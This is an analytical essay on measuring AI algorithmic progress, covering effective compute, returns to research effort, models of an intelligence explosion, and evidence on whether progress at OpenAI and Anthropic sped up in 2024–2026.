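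Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient over six years, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two effects were nearly independent, as a simple sum of a data effect and a model effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. Multiplying the two gains gives a 44-fold improvement, or 1.9-fold a year. That yearly rate is well below the 6-fold estimate of Ho and colleagues, but the experiments covered only public methods, pretraining and small models.

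The division between data and models may differ at the frontier. Patel and Han think that careful filtering helps small models most, because they have little capacity to spare for useless text. A very large model may do better with more text of lower quality. They also argue that model research mainly helped by making large training runs possible, because it kept them from becoming unstable or running out of memory.

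Effective compute measures an algorithmic improvement by how much extra compute the old method would need to match it. This multiplier is undefined if larger runs with the old method would fail, or if the old method's score levels off below the new one, because no amount of compute would then be enough.

Data causes another problem, because the same text can help a model with one subject and not with another. Suppose a developer adds a large amount of mathematics to its training text. Its new model might need only a tenth of the compute to match an older model's mathematics score, but just as much compute as before to match the older model's history score. The multiplier would be 10 for mathematics and 1 for history, so an average would understate the gain in mathematics and show a gain in history that didn't happen.

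### Catching up with an old result

Many estimates of algorithmic progress measure how quickly the compute needed to match an existing result falls. This catch-up progress can be much faster than progress at the frontier. The figure in the title of one analysis, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, is the highest of its main estimates. The median across its capability levels was about 16× per year.

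A commenter objected that the developers of two of the starting points, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which makes those models easy to match with less. Excluding them lowered the 60-fold figure to 44-fold and barely changed the median, so they don't explain the result. The commenter also suggested reporting separate rates for catching up with efficient and inefficient developers, which still seems right.

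Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is another reason why catching up is quick. In an early case that Epoch AI's post describes, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. On an effective-compute axis this counts as a gain of more than 30-fold. But DistilBERT's developers couldn't have used distillation to build a model 30 times as large and far better than any teacher. DistilBERT's performance depended partly on the teacher's training compute, which the axis leaves out, so Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models.

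According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, and a small open project called nanochat now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. By the essay's guess, cheaper hardware contributed 6-fold to this 600-fold saving, better data 8-fold, better learning algorithms 5-fold and engineering 2.5-fold. If so, less than a third of the saving (in logarithms) came from what most people would call algorithms. Excluding hardware, the cost fell 1.9-fold a year, the same rate as in Patel and Han's experiments and far below 16-fold.

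If a new method cuts the compute needed to reach every score by the same factor, that factor applies both to developers who are catching up and to those at the frontier. But the transformer's advantage grew with scale, and distillation mostly helps developers who are behind. In such cases, the compute multiplier for reaching last year's score may be very different from the multiplier for this year's best model.

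### Why the curve comes out smooth

These problems all concern the accuracy of the multiplier. Even a perfectly accurate multiplier would leave a logical problem, which matters more for arguments about sudden progress.

Let g(C) be the score that a reference method reaches with compute C. A new model, built with any method at all, scores y. Its effective compute E is by definition the amount at which the reference method would also score y:

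g(E) = y

So the new model lies exactly on the reference curve, and it would have done so even if it had scored much higher or lower, because E would have changed to match. If the reference curve is smooth, a plot of scores against effective compute will be smooth too, however abruptly the methods improved.

The move from LSTMs to transformers shows how a breakthrough looks when measured in effective compute. Suppose a developer trains an LSTM and a transformer with the same compute, X, at 2017 levels, where the transformer has a 77-fold advantage. Suppose also that LSTM loss falls as C^(−0.05), as in the earlier scaling-law example, and that the LSTM reaches a loss of 4.0.

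| | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | X | X |
| Effective compute, counted in LSTMs | X | 77X |
| Loss | 4.0 | 3.2 |

On a plot of loss against training compute, the transformer is directly below the LSTM, and the gap is obvious. If the horizontal axis is effective compute instead, the transformer moves almost two powers of ten to the right. An LSTM trained with 77X would also have a loss of 3.2, so both models are on the old LSTM line, and the breakthrough looks like a large increase in compute.

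The leap is still there, but it now appears as a jump in effective compute when effective compute is plotted against the date. At the historical average of 2.8-fold a year, a 77-fold gain is about four years of algorithmic progress at once. A plot of capability against effective compute hides such jumps, so it cannot establish on its own that AI progress has no breakthroughs.

The equation that Ho and colleagues use has the same property. If each model's own b goes into its multiplier, capability becomes a straight line in log effective compute because b absorbs everything that compute doesn't explain, so the straight line would not be a finding about AI. This doesn't affect their capability scores, which they estimate without any information about compute or dates.

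One workaround is to give all models from the same year the same multiplier for better algorithms. If the multiplier grows 6-fold every year regardless of what anyone invents, a model that uses an unusually good new method lands above the trend line, and the gap is visible again. But the axis then depends partly on the date. If training compute also grows at a steady 5-fold a year, effective compute grows 30-fold a year, and plotting against it is the same as plotting against the date with the axis relabeled.

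### When the axis carries information

Analysts can learn something new from an effective-compute axis if they calibrate it on one task and test it on another. The calibration fixes each model's position on the axis but doesn't force scores on the second task to follow a smooth curve, so either a smooth curve or a break there is a finding.

Ho and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their capability scores. They fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models whose time horizons METR had measured, then checked it on the other 40%. The fit was good, with an R² of 0.85. Results on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, gave only 0.75. Claude models did better on coding benchmarks than their overall capability implied.

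With the average k of 0.168, the line predicts that a tenfold increase in effective compute will make the time horizon about 4 times as long. The three families' individual values of k give a range of 2.8 to 5.5 times. The prediction would fail if a new method had a large multiplier on ordinary benchmarks but added almost nothing to the time horizon.

Pretraining loss is another possible basis for calibration, with scores on Anthropic's capabilities index as the test. 机器之心 lists both figures for the company's recent models:

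| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

A straight line from the first model to the last comes within 3.5 points of all the others, so loss predicts the index fairly well for these models. It can't reliably rank models with similar losses, since Opus 5.5 scores higher than the August model despite having a higher loss. Loss predicts the index clearly less well for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, because it leaves out reinforcement learning. It therefore works as an axis only while reinforcement learning changes little or improves in step with pretraining.

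OpenAI's models are a harder test because their loss has fallen much faster since early 2026. An axis calibrated on loss would therefore show effective compute speeding up enormously, but the capabilities index did not speed up as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Researchers disagree about why. A given fall in loss may now add less to benchmark scores than it used to, or the benchmarks may miss part of what these models have learned.

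## Would progress look smooth against research effort?

Effective compute measures how much better methods have become, but not how much work it took to improve them. Plotting progress against research effort accounts for that work too. This matters most if AI systems come to do the research, because the effort available then depends on the progress already made. Progress that is steady per unit of effort can then speed up every year.

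### Chip designers who run on their own chips

A thought experiment by Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, shows how. Human engineers think at a constant speed, and in his example they double the speed of computers every 18 months. Now suppose the engineers are programs running on the computers they design. The first doubling still takes 18 months. After that they think twice as fast, so they fit the next 18 months of thinking into 9 months on the calendar, and the doubling after that takes 4.5 months:

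18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months

After three years, computers would be infinitely fast. But every doubling took the engineers the same 18 months of thinking, so on an axis that counts their thinking time, nothing unusual happened. (If they moved to faster chips continuously instead of once per doubling, they would reach infinity after about 26 months.)

Yudkowsky doesn't believe these numbers. Chips would run into physical limits, and faster engineers might also need faster tools and sensors. He defends only the qualitative prediction that chips would improve faster than before. In 2001 he had put the question to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who was extending Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of chips, past the arrival of superhuman machines. Kurzweil replied that such machines would keep Moore's law going. Yudkowsky thinks this reverses cause and effect, because the 18 months depend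 on how fast the engineers work, not on calendar time. Minds running a million times as fast as ours would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and it's hard to believe they would still need 18 months for the next generation of chips.

The economist Robin Hanson distrusts this kind of argument. As Yudkowsky reports the dispute, Hanson prefers to extend curves that people have measured, because new theoretical quantities are easy to invent and hard to check. Knowledge, difficulty and effort are much harder to measure than the number of transistors on a chip, which is a problem for this axis.

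*Sustained Strong Recursion*, an earlier version of the thought experiment, considers another objection, that Moore's law is already recursive because chip engineers use computers. The objection is partly right, since nobody could design a chip with two billion transistors by hand. But faster computers speed up only some of an engineer's work, and the engineer still thinks at human speed.

### Falling returns behind a straight line

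The thought experiment assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking. With real chips, successive doublings have taken more and more, according to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020). From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or 35% a year with continuous compounding, while research effort rose 18-fold. Research productivity, meaning each researcher's contribution to the growth rate, therefore fell 6.8% a year.

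A plot against the date shows none of this. The line is straight because the industry added researchers at about the rate needed to keep it straight, which may not be a coincidence. Bloom and colleagues note that many research programmes treat the doubling as a target, and Yudkowsky suggests that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to meet expectations, even if the underlying difficulty rose unevenly.

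Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Their estimate of an 18-fold rise covers 30 chip firms and 11 equipment makers. The rise is 8-fold with a narrower definition of chip research and 26-fold with a broader one. For Intel alone it is about 350-fold, mostly because Intel was tiny in 1971. The paper assumes that transistor density grew at a constant rate, so the fall in research productivity it reports is just the inverse of the rise in effort. The data therefore can't show whether progress was smooth per unit of effort from year to year.

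Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions whether exponential growth is the right standard. By its count, chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s. The next doubling would add as much density as all the earlier ones combined, so we shouldn't be surprised that it takes many more researchers. Measured in transistors added, a researcher's output in 2014 was more than 100,000 times what it was in 1971. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. As with the benchmark scores discussed earlier, the trend depends on which vertical scale we choose.

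### One curve, three input paths

The standard equation for such cases comes from the economist Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors. Applied to AI, it is:

dA/dt = δ × A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, E is research effort per year and δ is a constant. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. λ measures how well researchers work in parallel and is below 1 if they partly duplicate each other's work. The ratio r = λ/β is the return to research effort. When effort grows exponentially, efficiency eventually grows r times as fast.

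Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, solve the equation by collecting the terms in A on one side and integrating. With λ = 1, the solution is:

A^β = A₀^β + βδ × (effort since the start)

If cumulative effort includes the work that produced the starting level A₀, A is proportional to that effort raised to the power 1/β. Plotted with both axes on log scales, this relationship is a straight line with slope r. The line is the same whether researchers spread the work over a century or finish it in a year.

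Suppose β = 0.5, so r = 2. Doubling the total effort then quadruples A, and each doubling of A takes 1.41 times as much effort as the one before. The table shows this relationship for three input paths, all with a first doubling of 12 months.

| Doubling of A | Effort needed (first = 1) | Months if effort is constant | Months if effort doubles every two years | Months if effort is proportional to A |
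|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 1.4 | 17 | 12 | 8.5 |
| 3rd | 2 | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| 4th | 2.8 | 34 | 12 | 4.2 |
| 5th | 4 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

The third path is the one to expect if AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of chips. More efficient algorithms would let the same chips do more research, so effort would grow in proportion to A. Each doubling would take 1.41 times as much effort, but twice as much effort would be available, so it would take 1.41/2, or 0.71, times as long as the last. The times then add up to a finite total:

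12 / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 41 months

If the equation still held, A would pass any given level before that date. With λ = 1, each doubling takes 2^(β−1) times as long as the one before. The doublings get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if r is below 1. If r is 1, A grows exponentially.

Yudkowsky's engineers correspond to β = 0. For real chips, Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 0.2, which makes r about 5. Research productivity in the chip industry fell quickly because effort rose quickly, not because ideas were running out unusually fast. If the industry had kept its effort at the 1971 level, the equation implies that density would have risen about 1,000-fold by 2014 instead of about 3 million-fold. With β = 0.2, if chips did the designing and their research output rose in proportion to density, each doubling would still take only 0.57 times as long as the last.

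For the US economy as a whole, β is 3.4 and r is about 0.3. A long exponential trend in time is compatible with an r on either side of 1, because research effort that grows exponentially can produce exponential progress at any positive β. Yudkowsky argued that any regular difficulty curve steep enough to prevent an explosion would wrongly imply that human engineers could only have made slower-than-exponential progress. That would be true if the number of engineers had been constant, but US research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s.

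### What would stop the doublings

No real quantity reaches infinity, so the equation must fail somewhere on the third path. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, examine where it could fail. In their version, better algorithms affect later progress by changing how hard the remaining ideas are to find and by making the AI systems that help with research more capable. Progress accelerates by itself if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of improvement by more than 1% through both effects combined, with all outside inputs held constant.

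Either effect could weaken. AI systems might run short of good data, human help with the parts of research they can't do, or compute for experiments, training, or running the systems themselves. An acceleration could then begin and later fade. In the worked example, suppose β rose from 0.5 to 1.5 after the fifth doubling. Each later doubling would take longer than the last, and the line against cumulative effort would also bend, with its slope falling from 2 to an eventual 0.67. Unlike the earlier acceleration, this slowdown would be visible on both axes.

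Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models the shortage of human help. Research consists of many tasks, and human researchers concentrate on those AI can't do. Under his assumption about how well one task can substitute for another, automating half of the tasks raises research output at most sixfold, even with unlimited AI labour. To go further, AI systems have to learn more of the tasks, but without gains in efficiency the same compute is then spread over more work. An explosion therefore requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough.

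Bottlenecks may also ease as progress continues. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple simulation in which fully automated software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't change that result if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough.

### Estimates of the return to effort

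Erdil and colleagues estimated r for the US economy and for five kinds of software.

| Field | Measure of effort | r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity | research spending divided by wages | 0.25 | standard error 0.06, if effort matters at all |
| Stockfish, a chess program | test runs per day | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming | authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
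| Computer vision | authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers, programs for logic problems | authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

The ranges are 90% intervals. Most of the software estimates are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above it. The last four rows each use a single average rate of improvement over several years, so they can't show whether the equation fits, let alone whether progress was smooth.

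Stockfish has much better data, with 255 measurements of the program's strength and a daily count of tests. Its efficiency improved 55% a year while testing grew 23% a year, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. Fitting the whole series gives 0.83. The shortcut of dividing growth rates works best when both quantities grow exponentially, and it can mislead when λ is small. For Stockfish, λ is about 0.4, and the shortcut wrongly puts r above 1.

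Stockfish also provides the clearest evidence that progress is not smooth against research effort. Its efficiency jumped in 2020, when developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. To fit the data, Erdil and colleagues had to use a version of the equation that allows random jumps, and jumps this large are uncommon even in their simulations of that version. Part of the jump may come from measuring effort in test runs on Stockfish, which leaves out the work other people had already put into neural networks.

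A more basic weakness of the US productivity data is that productivity and research effort both rose so steadily that the two series are almost perfectly correlated. For separating β from λ, 66 years of data carry about as much information as three independent points. Erdil and colleagues could not reject the possibility that this measure of effort had no effect on productivity at all. They don't conclude that research is useless, but evidence that the effect is real has to come from elsewhere. Even for Stockfish, where testing does seem to matter (p = 0.004), people may have run more tests because the program was improving quickly.

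In newer estimates for recent AI, Tadepalli puts the return at 1.07 on the efficiency side (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 on the capability side, which concerns the share of tasks that AI can do. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. Existing estimates of how fast AI efficiency improves differ tenfold, and this rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress, and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

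An r slightly above 1 would not feel sudden for a long time. With r = 1.07, λ = 1 and effort proportional to A, each doubling takes 96% as long as the last. If the first took a year, the limit would be more than 22 years away. Estimates this close to 1 are also sensitive to small corrections. Davidson points out that growing training compute inflates estimates of r, because many methods help more at larger scales. Correcting for this in his invented example would cut r by about a quarter. He expects the real effect to be small, but even a 7% cut would bring 1.07 down to about 1.

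### Putting a price on effort

One way to get a better effort axis is to choose a small problem and measure how much effort each improvement took. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss on fixed hardware as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2.

In July 2026, researchers published an estimate of the human labour behind this progress. Two leading contestants told them that six of their records had taken 5 to 40 hours each. Together, those records had improved the time by 9.8%. The researchers also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record from the code and discussion, then raised its estimates because they were lower than the contestants' own. They settled on about 16 hours per 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

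Early records cost only about $200 per 1% improvement, because contestants were mostly importing techniques that others had already developed. A plot against the contest's own labour therefore begins with a steep rise, which would presumably be gentler if the plot also counted the earlier research. Since then the average cost per 1% has been fairly steady, and no single record has improved the time by more than 8%. The work behind individual records was less regular. Contestants spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and one record took only ten minutes once someone had the idea.

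A constant number of hours per 1% gain in speed means that β is close to zero, as in Yudkowsky's thought experiment. The researchers doubt that this would hold over a wider range, and the evidence for it is weak. The steady stretch covers only about one doubling of speed. With β = 0.5, the hours per 1% gain would have risen 41% over that stretch. The hour figures come from contestants' memories or a language model's guesses, and errors in them could easily hide such a rise.

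The same dollar axis can show how AI agents compare with people. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and human contestants achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. Six models each worked on the contest, starting from its 78th record, with up to $10,000 for computing and model use.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
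|---|---|---|
| Improvement that held up on retesting | about 1.5% | about 1% |
| Expenditure horizon at $2,500 of human labour per 1% | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| Horizon at $1,000 per 1% | $120 | $160 |
| Horizon at $10,000 per 1% | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, produced no improvements that held up. The agents typically made some gains early and then levelled off, while people had kept improving the record at a steady cost. At least in this contest, an extra dollar of agent labour did not buy the same progress as an extra dollar of human labour. This is a problem for the third input path, which treats AI effort as equivalent to more human effort. Developers have since released stronger models, so these horizons are probably out of date.

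The horizons also depend heavily on the assumed price of human work, as the table shows. The comparison isn't quite fair to the agents either, because the human price includes only labour. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs, partly because the setup was wasteful.

### Labour, experiments and talent

A dollar axis adds spending on labour and experiments together, but one may not be able to replace the other. One NanoGPT contestant said that the bottleneck was ideas, not compute. That is plausible when a training run takes two minutes, but less so when an experiment takes weeks on thousands of chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses limited data to estimate how easily AI companies can swap labour for compute. In its baseline model, the two are strong substitutes. When the model accounts for the growing cost of experiments at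 the frontier, they become strong complements, so more labour achieves little without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues make experimental compute the only input, so an explosion driven by AI labour is impossible in their model.

If experiments are the bottleneck, a burst of AI labour would barely raise efficiency, so a curve of efficiency against labour would flatten. It would look as if ideas had suddenly become harder to find. The same progress could look normal when plotted against experimental compute. Tadepalli's 49% doesn't account for this possibility, because his model includes only the compute that runs the AI researchers.

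Differences in talent are another difficulty. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he separates what AI systems can do from how much work they do. Bloom and colleagues use wages to adjust for talent, assuming that less able researchers earn less. An AI agent's price can't be used the same way, because it depends on chips and competition and has fallen quickly even for work of the same quality.

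Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each gain in AI capability raises the productivity of AI research, which avoids having to count research effort. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if every extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised that productivity by at least 15%. Using engineers' reports of how much AI speeds them up, they put the actual figure at around 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think it has been rising. They call this calculation rough, and such self-reports are uncertain evidence. To improve the estimate, they ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

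## Has AI progress sped up since 2024, or have its inputs?

Several measures of AI capability have risen faster since 2024. By the chain rule, this can mean that an input grew faster, that the same growth in input began to produce larger gains, or that researchers improved their methods faster. Methods can improve faster because a company hires more researchers, gives them more computing power for experiments, or has AI systems do part of the work. Only the last of these would be the start of the feedback loop described in the previous section.

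### Faster against the date

In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four measures to see which forecast best. The curves were a straight line, a line with at most one bend, a pair of separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and five curves that bend upwards to different degrees. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to only the early data, checked its predictions (mainly for the following six months), then added one more data point and repeated the process. This penalises curves that fit the past only because they are flexible.

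The pair of lines did best across three of the measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. A single straight line did best on the fourth, WeirdML V2, but Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break. On any one of the three accelerating measures, several upward-bending curves also forecast well. The study is good evidence that progress sped up, but it doesn't show whether progress sped up once or is still accelerating.

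Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024.

METR's figures suggest a larger speed-up in the time horizon's growth. METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a later update put the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. A 40% speed-up would have shortened a seven-month doubling time only to five months.

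METR extended the measure and published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, and the summary gives a doubling time of four months. It attributes this figure to the original plot, but the figure is much closer to METR's later estimate. Models did worse on work that called for judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

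The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete METR's tasks. A systematic error in those times could move every model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is expected on a log axis, where multiplying every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line without changing its slope. The slope would be too shallow if the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled than those it timed on the easier ones. METR would then have underestimated how long the harder tasks take a typical person, and the true horizon would have grown faster than the plot suggests.

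Some tenfold increases in time horizon are harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models crossed the easy range in 2023 and 2024, which may have contributed to the apparent speed-up in 2024. It can't explain the short doubling times since then, because the models were already past that range.

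Two measures that come from inside AI companies changed pace later:

| Measure | Earlier pace | Later pace | When it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ECI score | – | 1.9 times as fast | April 2024 |
| METR's time horizon | doubled every 7 months | doubles every 3.5 months | 2024 |
| Anthropic's index (AECI) | – | about twice as fast | October 2025 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | fell 0.022 a year | falls 0.156 a year | February 2026 |

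The dates span almost two years, so one cause that affected the whole industry at once is unlikely to explain all four.

### Reinforcement learning as a new input

The 2024 break coincided with the first reasoning models, when developers began to scale up compute for reinforcement learning, which they had used little before. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that the time horizon grew faster because this compute was rapidly catching up with compute for pretraining, which can happen only once.

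Suppose a developer starts by using 1% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, then increases pretraining compute fivefold a year and reinforcement learning compute 50-fold. The two are equal after two years, and reinforcement learning compute can't keep growing faster than total training compute for much longer. Its growth then falls from 50-fold a year to fivefold, or from 1.7 tenfold increases a year to 0.7. If each tenfold increase adds the same amount to a test score, reinforcement learning's yearly contribution falls by more than half, even though the method is as effective as before.

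The suggestion dates from around the release of GPT-5, when its author thought the catching-up was almost complete. If it stopped soon, the author expected it to have brought the long-term trend forward by less than a year in total. If the doubling time of four months describes recent models, the fast pace has lasted longer than the author expected. Developers may have found more room to scale reinforcement learning, or something else may now be driving the fast pace.

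### OpenAI's loss and two years of stored progress

Cotra and Denain found a sevenfold break in OpenAI's pretraining loss. The break doesn't depend on the unreleased internal model, which they left out of the fit, but its size is uncertain. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR puts the increase at roughly four- to tenfold, depending on how it fits the trend.

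An obvious explanation is that OpenAI released several years of progress in a few months. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that this is the null hypothesis and that METR's report should have included it. By this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then use a compute overhang for several larger training runs. Outside estimates are that the largest runs usually take three to four months, so the five to six months that gw puts between Spud and GPT-6.2 would be enough for another run.

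The losses of OpenAI's models make the stall plausible. Loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but thezvi finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. METR's slow trend line covers both the early fall and the flat years after it.

A stall could explain most of the break. METR's slow line falls 0.044 in the two years before February 2026, and the fast line falls 0.117 in the nine months after it, which is about seven times the annual rate. If OpenAI had made the same progress evenly over the whole 33 months, loss would have fallen 0.059 a year. That is 2.7 times the slow rate, and slower than the 0.08 drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 if that took about a year. A stall doesn't rule out some speed-up in research during 2026, because nobody outside OpenAI knows when its researchers found the improvements.

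On a plot of loss against training compute, progress from the overhang would stay on the old curve, while progress from stored research would fall below it. But progress from AI-assisted research would also fall below it. To distinguish stored research from AI-assisted research, one would need to know how much work the improvements took and whether people or AI did it.

Neither of the two capability indexes, the ECI and METR's own Capability Index (MCI), shows a break when OpenAI's loss does, according to Techkoll. Three METR researchers proposed an explanation on 5 December 2026. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens, for example by reasoning at length before they answer. Both indexes let models use output tokens flexibly, so scores can rise while loss barely changes. If OpenAI mostly improved token use in 2024 and 2025 and pretraining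 in 2026, its index scores could have kept rising steadily as the source of the gains changed. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a research note, which it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

This would fit the 2024 break. OpenAI's capability scores started rising faster when reinforcement learning took off, while loss stayed nearly flat. In 2026 loss started falling faster, without a matching speedup in the scores. Someone who saw only one of the two plots would misdate OpenAI's acceleration by more than a year, or at least miss one of the two accelerations.

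METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat. A company that hasn't stalled has less to catch up on, so this also favours gw's explanation for OpenAI.

### A jump at Mythos, a steeper slope, or both?

Anthropic's index is the main public evidence that AI progress sped up again after 2024. From August to October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at the company. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team saw data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the previous pace.

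*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Estimates from the benchmarks alone run from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the analysis. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public version of METR's case therefore relies heavily on Anthropic's index, whose result depends on how the analyst treats one model, Claude Mythos Preview.

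The speed-up at Mythos Preview is 1.86-fold or 4.28-fold, depending on where the analyst places the break. We should expect a large difference when the period after the break is short. An analyst can mistake a one-time jump for a change in slope, and the shorter the period, the larger that change appears. Suppose an index normally rises 15 points a year and one model adds a one-time 5 points. Over the four months around that model, the index rises at 30 points a year, twice the usual pace. Over a full year, it rises 20 points, a third faster than usual.

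Mythos may have been such a jump. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with a jump at Mythos and no change in the rate of progress afterwards. He argues that Anthropic's internal models rule this out. Adding the most recent of these raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7-fold to about 1.9-fold.

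In another reanalysis, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had an AI model redraw METR's chart in several ways. When the fit allows both a separate jump for Mythos and a change in slope, the later slope is 1.63 times the earlier one. AI help should take a while to show up in new models, because researchers have to learn to use it and training takes months. If the steeper line starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, the ratio is 1.69. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice that pace only recently.

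Some of the data points are less independent than they look. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and dprkay infers that each pair comes from the same pretrained model. The two models in each pair differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress on a trend of 29 points a year. dprkay also thinks the pattern could be noise, since the error bars are wide.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the simplest explanation for a steeper slope, didn't cause the acceleration. It is less clear what this implies for the jump at Mythos. Mythos cost about five times as much as its predecessor, and dprkay wonders whether METR's statement concerns only the change in slope. Another possibility is that Mythos was on Anthropic's usual compute trend and some of the smaller Opus models around it were well below. Mythos would then look like a leap compared with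 those models, even though training compute had not grown unusually fast.

### Did AI labour or research compute speed up the work?

If training compute didn't grow faster, Anthropic must have improved its methods faster or found a new way to use its existing inputs. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though it thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a roughly 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI by measuring the share on a log scale, where 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8.

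The economist Karthik Tadepalli thinks METR's share is too high because it overlooks research compute, most of which goes on experiments. Better ideas are of little use to a company that can't test them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model for this:

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

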